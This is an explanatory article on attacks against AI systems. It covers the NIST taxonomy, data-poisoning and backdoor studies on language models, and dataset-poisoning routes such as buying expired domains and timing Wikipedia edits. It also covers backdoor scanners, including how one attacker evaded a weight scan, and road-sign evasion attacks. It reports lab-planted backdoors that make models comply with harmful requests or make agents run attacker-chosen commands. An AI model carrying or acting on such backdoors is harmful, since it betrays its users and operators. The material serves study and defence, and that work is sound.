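# Attacks on AI Systems: How They Are Compromised, What Private Data They Leak, and the Exposure of Brain Devices

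## Where an AI system can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Such systems sort email, recognise faces, read road signs and write text, and in some medical devices they translate brain activity into movement or speech. An attacker may want to make the system commit a particular mistake, stop it working, or obtain private information it holds. The research predates chatbots. In 2004 two groups showed how to get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2006 another group corrupted the data from which a security program learned to recognise computer worms. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared on a single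 preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

### Training and use

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. Write the input as x, the correct answer as y, the adjustable numbers (the parameters) as θ, and the model's output as f_θ(x). In a spam filter, x is an email, y is the label "spam" or "legitimate" that a person gave it, and f_θ(x) is the probability that the filter assigns to each label. A loss function, L(f_θ(x), y), measures how wrong an answer is. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training is the search for the parameters that make the sum of these losses, over all the examples in the data, as small as possible:

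θ* = arg min_θ Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The computer searches for θ* in small steps. It takes a batch of examples, works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, moves every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats. The developer then saves θ* in a file and deploys the model, which receives new inputs without labels and returns answers.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained with the same formula. Here x is a stretch of text and y is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The labels come from the text itself, so developers can train on whatever they collect from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the ideal training set for a model with 520 billion parameters is 11 trillion tokens. Developers then adjust θ in further rounds, using example answers written by people and human ratings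 of the model's own output, partly so that the model will refuse harmful requests. The last round maximises a score for human approval instead of minimising an error, but it also produces a new θ.

Almost all learning algorithms rest on the assumption, spelled out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A low total loss is good evidence of how the model will perform on more inputs of that kind, but very little evidence of how it will perform on an input designed to cause an error.

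### What the attacker changes or reads

The formula doubles as a map, because an attacker can go after any part of it.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) before or during training. The training procedure still works as designed, but it finds the parameters that best fit the corrupted data. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. According to Vassilev and colleagues, criminals made several attempts around 2016 to poison Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. They sent millions of emails to shift the filter so that their later messages would get through.

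Model tampering alters θ directly, or the file that holds it, without changing the training data. Most organisations that use a large model download one that somebody else trained, so whoever supplies the file controls what is in it. Researchers have built backdoors into pre-trained models, and these backdoors survived both the recipient's additional training and further safety training. The file can also carry ordinary malicious code, which attacks the computer that opens it without changing the model's answers.

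After training, the attacker can still choose the input x. An evasion attack holds θ fixed and searches for a slightly altered x that raises the loss that training lowered by adjusting θ, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it. For a language model, x consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and any emails or web pages that the application has fetched, all in one stream of tokens. Text in a stranger's web page can therefore work as a command, which is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in.

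In a privacy attack, the attacker can send queries and infer private information from the outputs without changing the system. As the formula shows, training lowers the loss on the examples in the dataset, so a model tends to have a lower loss on a record it was trained on than on a similar record from elsewhere. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data. In its simplest form, the attacker compares the record's loss with the average loss on training examples and guesses that the record was included if its loss is lower. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Training-data extraction goes further and recovers actual passages or records.

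### Goals, access and the threat model

Computer security has long classified harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people who should have it, integrity means that a system's data and behaviour stay as its owner intends, and availability means that legitimate users can rely on the system when they need it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) applied these properties to learning systems and defined confidentiality as covering both the model and its training data. Attackers can use the same technique to violate different properties. Poisoning a spam filter's training data so that it passes a particular sender's mail violates integrity. In a 2008 experiment, researchers attacked availability by filling spam training messages with long runs of words from legitimate email, until the filter blocked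 so much genuine mail that it became useless.

An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much as their goal. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they use the same interface as any customer. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model and craft a white-box attack on it that often works on the real target too. Attackers can also query the target directly, and they now typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

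Model theft, or model extraction, means obtaining a model's parameters or design, or building a copy that behaves like it, without the owner's consent. Attackers often do this by sending the model many queries and studying the answers. According to NIST, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial language models this way. A good copy lets the thief prepare white-box attacks in private and then use them on the original.

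A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, and an experimental result means little without one. A spammer, for example, wants his mail delivered, can send as much as he likes and may learn whether it arrived, but he has never seen the filter's parameters. A laboratory attack that needs those parameters can reveal weaknesses in the filter, but it provides little evidence of what this spammer could do.

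The few records of real evasion that NIST collects suggest that attackers use simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefit, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 images of web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fraudulent pages that imitate real ones) had been uncertain about. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The sample contained only uncertain cases, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confident in a wrong answer.

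### The NIST taxonomy

NIST released the current edition of its taxonomy on 24 March 2025 as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It uses the term "privacy" for what conventional security calls "confidentiality". Its main division is between predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

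| Attacker's goal | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data or model poisoning; inputs that drive up computing time | Data poisoning; direct or hidden prompts that waste computing time or block functions |
| Integrity | Evasion; targeted and backdoor poisoning; model poisoning | Direct and indirect prompt injection; targeted and backdoor poisoning; model poisoning |
| Privacy | Membership inference; reconstruction of training records; inference about the dataset as a whole; model extraction | Training-data extraction; theft of the developer's instructions; leaks from conversations and connected accounts; model extraction |
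| Misuse | No such category | Jailbreaks; further training that removes refusals; poisoning that plants a way round restrictions |

Misuse, which has no counterpart in attacks on predictive AI, covers attempts to get past an owner's restrictions on a system's output. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker is often the user, and the victim may be someone who has never used the system. The 2024 edition called this category abuse. Vassilev told SC Media, in *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, that the new name covers a wider range of exploits.

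The separate treatment also reflects how companies build generative systems. One firm collects the data and trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other firms adapt and connect to their own documents and tools. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compared such a model's role to that of an operating system and warned that it could become a single point of failure for everything that depends on it. Each connection to documents or tools also brings in more text from outside. When the application is an agent, meaning that the model's output triggers actions such as running code or sending email, an injected instruction can trigger those actions as well as corrupt an answer.

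### What defences can and cannot promise

Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report no equivalent proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, and they describe most defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work. These defences have often failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Inventors of defences have tended to test them against known attacks, which shows little about how they would perform against an opponent who has studied them.

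Defenses can also make a model less accurate. In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data, which makes the model harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a model's outputs can reveal about any single training record, but it does not protect against theft of the model. A parameter, ε, sets this limit, and smaller values are stricter. Stricter values reduce accuracy, so practitioners often choose looser ones. The US Census Bureau, for example, set ε at 19.61 for its 2020 release.

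Vassilev, one of the NIST authors, makes a broader claim in a paper he wrote alone. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends to AI the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails, the checks that decide which prompts may pass, as a finite set of rules, and derives that some harmful prompt will get through any fixed set. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST cited it in support of continuously monitoring and updating systems. Vassilev establishes that a gap exists but does not estimate how long an attacker would need to find one, and a guardrail that takes attackers months to get past is still worth having.

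The taxonomy advises application developers to assume that a model exposed to attackers can and will produce malicious output, and to limit in advance what that output can affect.

### Why there is often nothing to patch

An ordinary software flaw is usually an isolated mistake, such as an unchecked input or an account with too many permissions, which an engineer can correct with a patch. Learned misbehaviour is spread over the millions or billions of learned numbers in θ, so it can occur even when the program that runs the model has no errors. The developer can retrain the model, but retraining may disturb behaviour that was fine before, and other inputs may still fool the new model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have studied adversarial images for over a decade with little progress towards robust classifiers.

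Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on ordinary software in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. But a language model takes instructions and data through the same channel, and so far developers can only train it to tell them apart, which works imperfectly.

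The difference is one of degree, and Sinha and colleagues give two examples from outside AI. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch the specific exploits they know of and add layers of protection that make attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues want the existing security profession to treat AI the same way. They would record each unpatchable weakness as a class and each exploit as an instance of it. Others want separate reporting centres and rewards for people who find AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 82% of AI vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI.

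AI products also have many ordinary bugs, and each kind of weakness can make the other easier to exploit. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a conventional code-injection flaw that lets an attacker alter what a model reads, which makes prompt injection against other users possible. Such incidents are harder to investigate than usual. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that the same model may respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what went wrong.

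### The parts of a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface (BCI) combines a model of this kind with hardware that most AI systems lack. A sensor picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes that sit on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or that surgeons place on or in the brain. Electronics amplify the signal and turn it into numbers. The decoder, the f_θ of the training formula, takes a short stretch of those numbers as x and returns an intended movement, letter or word. Developers commonly fit the decoder to each user in a calibration session, in which the device records while the user attempts known actions, so users supply training data. A wireless link, often Bluetooth, connects the device to a phone, tablet or computer, where a companion app displays results, changes settings and may upload recordings to the manufacturer. Some devices also include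 a stimulator, which sends electrical current into the brain. Many of the stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease use settings chosen by a clinician and have no decoder.

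## Poisoning a language model with a few hundred documents

Anyone who publishes a web page may be writing training data for a future language model. The difficulty of poisoning a model this way depends on how much of that data an attacker has to write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough for every size of model they trained, even though the largest was more than 20 times the size of the smallest. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as the 0.1% used by Zhang and colleagues (2024). Large models looked comparatively safe on that assumption, since 0.1% of their data is more than almost anyone could plant. The 2025 study came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, with the UK government's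 AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, announced it on 9 October 2025 as a challenge to the percentage assumption.

### The experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had identified as the best use of computing power. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. They ran each combination three times, training 72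 models in total.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produce gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because someone could put the trigger on a web page and make the model useless to anyone whose assistant retrieved that page. The team chose this attack partly because they could measure it at any point during training, whereas some other backdoors, such as one that produces insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

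They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. If the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to the n tokens it produced, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, once unchanged and once with the trigger appended, and compared the perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

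With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, and they still wrote coherently when the trigger was absent. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish appeared after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and approached full strength by 200 to 300. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250, and halving or doubling its clean data left this number roughly the same.

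The result also held for a different behaviour. The developers of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, publish copies saved at intermediate points in training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point, adding documents in which three Latin words made the text switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model must be trained on poisoned text for a certain number of successive steps. A real attacker would rarely face this problem, because the poisoned documents would be scattered through a huge dataset.

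The team then poisoned fine-tuning, the later rounds of training on example answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% at every dataset size. In a formula fitted to these runs, the required number grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so it barely rises as the dataset grows. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data.

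### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

Before it trains on poisoned documents, a language model predicts ordinary words after the trigger. In the poisoned documents, random tokens follow the trigger instead. The model gives these tokens a very low probability, so the loss is large, and the training step adjusts the parameters to make them more probable. Because random tokens can't be predicted, the best adjustment is to spread the probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. Doing this everywhere would raise the loss on every clean document, but doing it only after the trigger does not, because the trigger appears in no clean documents. After a couple of hundred poisoned documents, these small adjustments reliably link the trigger to a nearly flat distribution. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the finished model samples from that distribution and produces gibberish. If German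 follows the trigger in the poisoned text, the same process raises the probability of German words.

This also suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them barely weakens the link. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Nobody has yet established how much each effect contributes.

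*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces such a link inside Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. A trigger of nine Latin tokens makes the model continue an English text in French. The first 10% to 20% of the model's layers combine these tokens into one signal. The middle layers carry the signal in a form unrelated to the one that normally distinguishes English from French. As a result, a test that identifies the language from the model's internal activity still detects English until late in the computation. *LLM Forensics* (2026), another study of the Gaperon models, identifies internal features whose removal suppresses the switch. In its early tests, however, the released models did not respond reliably to their triggers, plausibly because the developers had included very few trigger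 examples.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to guess it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Just after poisoning, Pythia also reacted to some strings that only resembled the trigger, and a tester might find one of those by chance. Further training on clean text quickly removed these false reactions, but the backdoor faded slowly. Poison planted early in training is therefore harder to find by accident.

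Data poisoning works on any model whose training data an attacker can tamper with, including the decoders that interpret EEG recordings. An attacker who can replace the finished model file does not need to poison the data.

### A fixed number against a fixed percentage

Souly and colleagues counted an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so 250 documents contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the number of tokens an attacker would have to write to control 0.1% of the data.

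| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that sufficed in the experiment | 250 | 250 |

If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker would have to write about 22 times as much for the large model as for the small one. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough for both models, although they made up only one token in 620,000 of the larger dataset. A bigger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put the documents. In NIST's example, a model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion training tokens. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would be about 0.000004% of the data, whereas 0.1% would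 take about 6.5 million documents. Nobody has tested that, and the larger model in the experiment, with 13 billion parameters, is small compared with the largest commercial models.

Anthropic adds that an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

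### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues planted a harmless behaviour, gibberish output, and measured it in models that had not yet had the further training developers give a product. They tested later training only on a small scale. As a stand-in for safety training, they took the models they had poisoned to switch into German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. But these examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot target it so precisely. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, while backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests mostly did not.

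Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack meant to make a model download and run a program of the attacker's choice, following it from pretraining to the finished agent. The trigger was any folder path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's own machines. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data. This stage included training on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks that a program could mark.

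After this training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The clean training had helped the attacker, because the backdoor had little effect until the models had learned the format of a conversation. A different trigger, a rare string hidden in material that the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of requests to the largest model. Without a trigger, the command almost never appeared. General benchmark scores were 58.5% with poisoning and 58.3% without it.

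The planted documents that produced the 92.7% result stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a changelog or a forum answer might. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, the figure fell to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary prose teaches the model the rule as if it were a fact, and that nothing in later training corrects it.

Their attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest agent still issued the command on 1.4% of requests, though this figure comes from a single training run and the researchers attribute some of the variation at low rates to chance. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker whose trigger reaches many users. The figure of 250 applies to simple behaviours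 measured before later training, and the number required for an attack like this one is unknown.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Poisoned training data can do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) examines false medical claims in The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. Its central result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate.

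That is eight times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, for a much weaker effect. This makes sense because nothing in the rest of the data counteracts a made-up trigger, whereas false claims about vaccines compete with all the accurate text on the subject. However, the false claims can reach any patient or doctor who asks about vaccines, without anyone planting a trigger in the conversation. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, reports that here too the benchmarks failed, as the most popular open-source tests of medical models did not identify the poisoned ones.

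Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their method compares the medical claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that the graph does not support. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%. This implies that about four in five warnings were correct. The check does not depend on how an error got into the model, so it can also catch ordinary mistakes. Its coverage is limited to what the graph contains, and it could wrongly flag a finding that is true but new.

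### How poison could enter public datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) described two ways to poison training data without breaking into a system. One relied on the fact that publishers distributed large datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the content from those addresses. The publisher checked the pages when compiling the list, but the list then stayed the same for years while some of the domains expired. An attacker could buy an expired domain and put new content at the old address, and everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would receive it. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different pages.

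The other route, which they called frontrunning, used Wikipedia. Many developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia instead of the live site. The snapshot program visited articles in a documented, predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach an article and edit the text shortly before. Even if volunteers then corrected the live article, as they usually do with vandalism, the false version would stay in the snapshot. According to Souly and colleagues, the 2023 study estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, equal to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training dataset. That share is more than 1,600 times the share that 250 documents took up in the 13-billion-parameter model's data. Hu and colleagues note that Graf and colleagues (2026) found that planted content can also pass through realistic pipelines for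 collecting and cleaning web text.

All the successful attacks on language models described here took place in laboratories. Souly and colleagues used a commercial service, but they put the backdoors into their own copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, not the model other customers used. The documented crimes used simpler methods. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers routinely buy expired domains to exploit the trust that people and software still place in them, and the spammers who attacked Gmail's filter used no hidden trigger.

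### Filtering the data

The most direct defence is to track provenance, meaning where each document came from and whether it has changed. If a dataset's publisher lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each page, users can detect a substituted page, but the check also rejects pages with legitimate updates. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. This advice is limited because attackers can also poison Wikipedia, which most developers would count as a trusted source.

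Developers can also try to filter out the poisoned documents, but this is difficult because an attack needs so few of them. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. Anthropic argues that defenders still have an advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that argument in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed one model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer thousands of general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer in which pattern-matching rules or another model detected the subject or any warmth towards it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary training data for teaching concision, yet other models fine-tuned on them began to name the subject as their favourite. The success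 rate varied widely. For Ronald Reagan, it was 96% in one model and 6% in another, compared with zero after training on clean data.

Filters that stopped simpler attacks failed against this one. The researchers tested 11 defences on the data, including a model given an exact description of the attack and another that paraphrased every answer, and none stopped it consistently. But the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and most of the experiments used datasets made up entirely of them. So not every poisoning attack works with a near-constant number of poisoned examples, and an attacker who can add only a few hundred to a large collection could not count on this method.

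### Scanning and repairing the model

After training, a developer or customer can search the model for a backdoor. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, so Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, from 2026, prompts a suspect model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, looks for recurring strings, and tests which of them alter the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

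The method works only if the poison appears in the text the model writes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, and a trigger that depends on tone leaves no fixed string to recover. But an attacker could choose such a trigger for that reason.

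Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scanned the parameters for the trigger without running the model. In two small models, the scan ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew about the scan. This attacker kept some layers fixed during the poisoned training and filled them with noise, which reduced the scan's success to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor. Traces of the trigger remained in the parameters, but the scan no longer ranked them first.

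A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes doing this effectively in a deployed model as an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, that made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models tested.

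Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do. Whatever triggers their backdoor, the model has to issue a command before it can cause damage. The operator can run commands in an isolated environment, allow only those on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm the risky ones. These controls would not catch a false statement about a vaccine, which causes harm when people believe it.

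## Altered road signs and the cars that read them

Many cars on sale use a forward-facing camera and a model that recognises traffic signs to display the speed limit or warn of a stop sign. An attacker can try to deceive such a car by altering a sign beside a public road, without access to the car's software or training data. Researchers have published ways of doing this since at least 2017, mostly against models they had trained themselves. Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, carried out the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of those systems, but the attacks overall succeeded much less often than earlier papers had suggested. One likely reason is that the cars keep signs in memory after recognising them.

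### How many small changes add up

These are evasion attacks. The attacker calculates how nudging each pixel of the input would change the loss, much as training does for each parameter. The result is a list of numbers called the gradient, written ∇ₓL, in which a positive entry means that brightening that pixel raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

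x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The sign function discards the size of each entry in the gradient and keeps only its sign, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves up or down by the same small amount, whichever makes the model's answer worse.

A simple linear model shows why this works. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score, and a positive score means "stop sign". The attacker lowers each input by 0.05 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.05 where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but 1,000 of them lower it by 5. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), it gives an image with a score of 2 an 88% probability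 of being a stop sign. The attack lowers the score to −3 and the probability to 5%.

Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is about 0.005 × √1,000, or 0.16, which is why ordinary camera noise seldom causes an error like this. In general, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each one stays the same, and a photograph contains many thousands of them. (So does a long EEG recording, and researchers have perturbed those as well.)

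Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. In a test on handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people could still read the digits. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

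They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found that networks were noticeably less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The worked example therefore shows how small changes accumulate, but it probably doesn't fully explain why real networks fail.

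### Why an attack carries over to another model

A car manufacturer does not publish its model's parameters, so an attacker has to calculate the gradient on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow's team suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, and that an attack only has to change the image in roughly the direction that increases the model's error.

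In the linear example, a second model might also have weights of size 0.1 but match the first model's signs for only 600 of the 1,000 inputs. The attacker's shifts would lower its score 600 times and raise it 400 times, for a net drop of 200 × 0.005 = 1. The attack would be a fifth as strong as it was on the first model, but it would still push the score the wrong way, and larger shifts could make up the difference. How well an attack transfers depends on how alike the two models are. A third type of classifier, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has learned, agreed with the original network on just 54.3% of their shared mistakes.

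### From a digital image to a roadside

Altering a physical road sign is harder than altering a digital image, where an attacker can set every pixel exactly. The camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles and in varying light. The attacker cannot alter the trees or buildings behind it, and any changes to the sign must be large enough for the camera to register and use colours that a printer can reproduce.

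Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these conditions into the search for a sticker design. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the alteration δ that minimises:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of L(f_θ(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The last term is the most important. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions, some photographed and some simulated by cropping the image or changing its brightness. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in that picture, and y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". Minimising the average loss against y* produces a single design that works tolerably well in all the pictures, whereas a digital attack would produce a perfect design for one of them. M is a mask that confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign, NPS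 penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes.

The researchers chose the mask by first letting the changes cover the whole sign and noting where they were concentrated. They then limited the changes to those areas, using black and white shapes that a passer-by might take for graffiti or abstract art.

The researchers tested the stickers on a real stop sign, using two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one mostly on German ones. For the first classifier, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The abstract design made the classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of sampled frames. Against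 the second classifier, the success rates were 80% for photographs and 87.5% for video. A different design, in which the stickers spelled out words like ordinary graffiti, succeeded in only 66.67% of the photographs.

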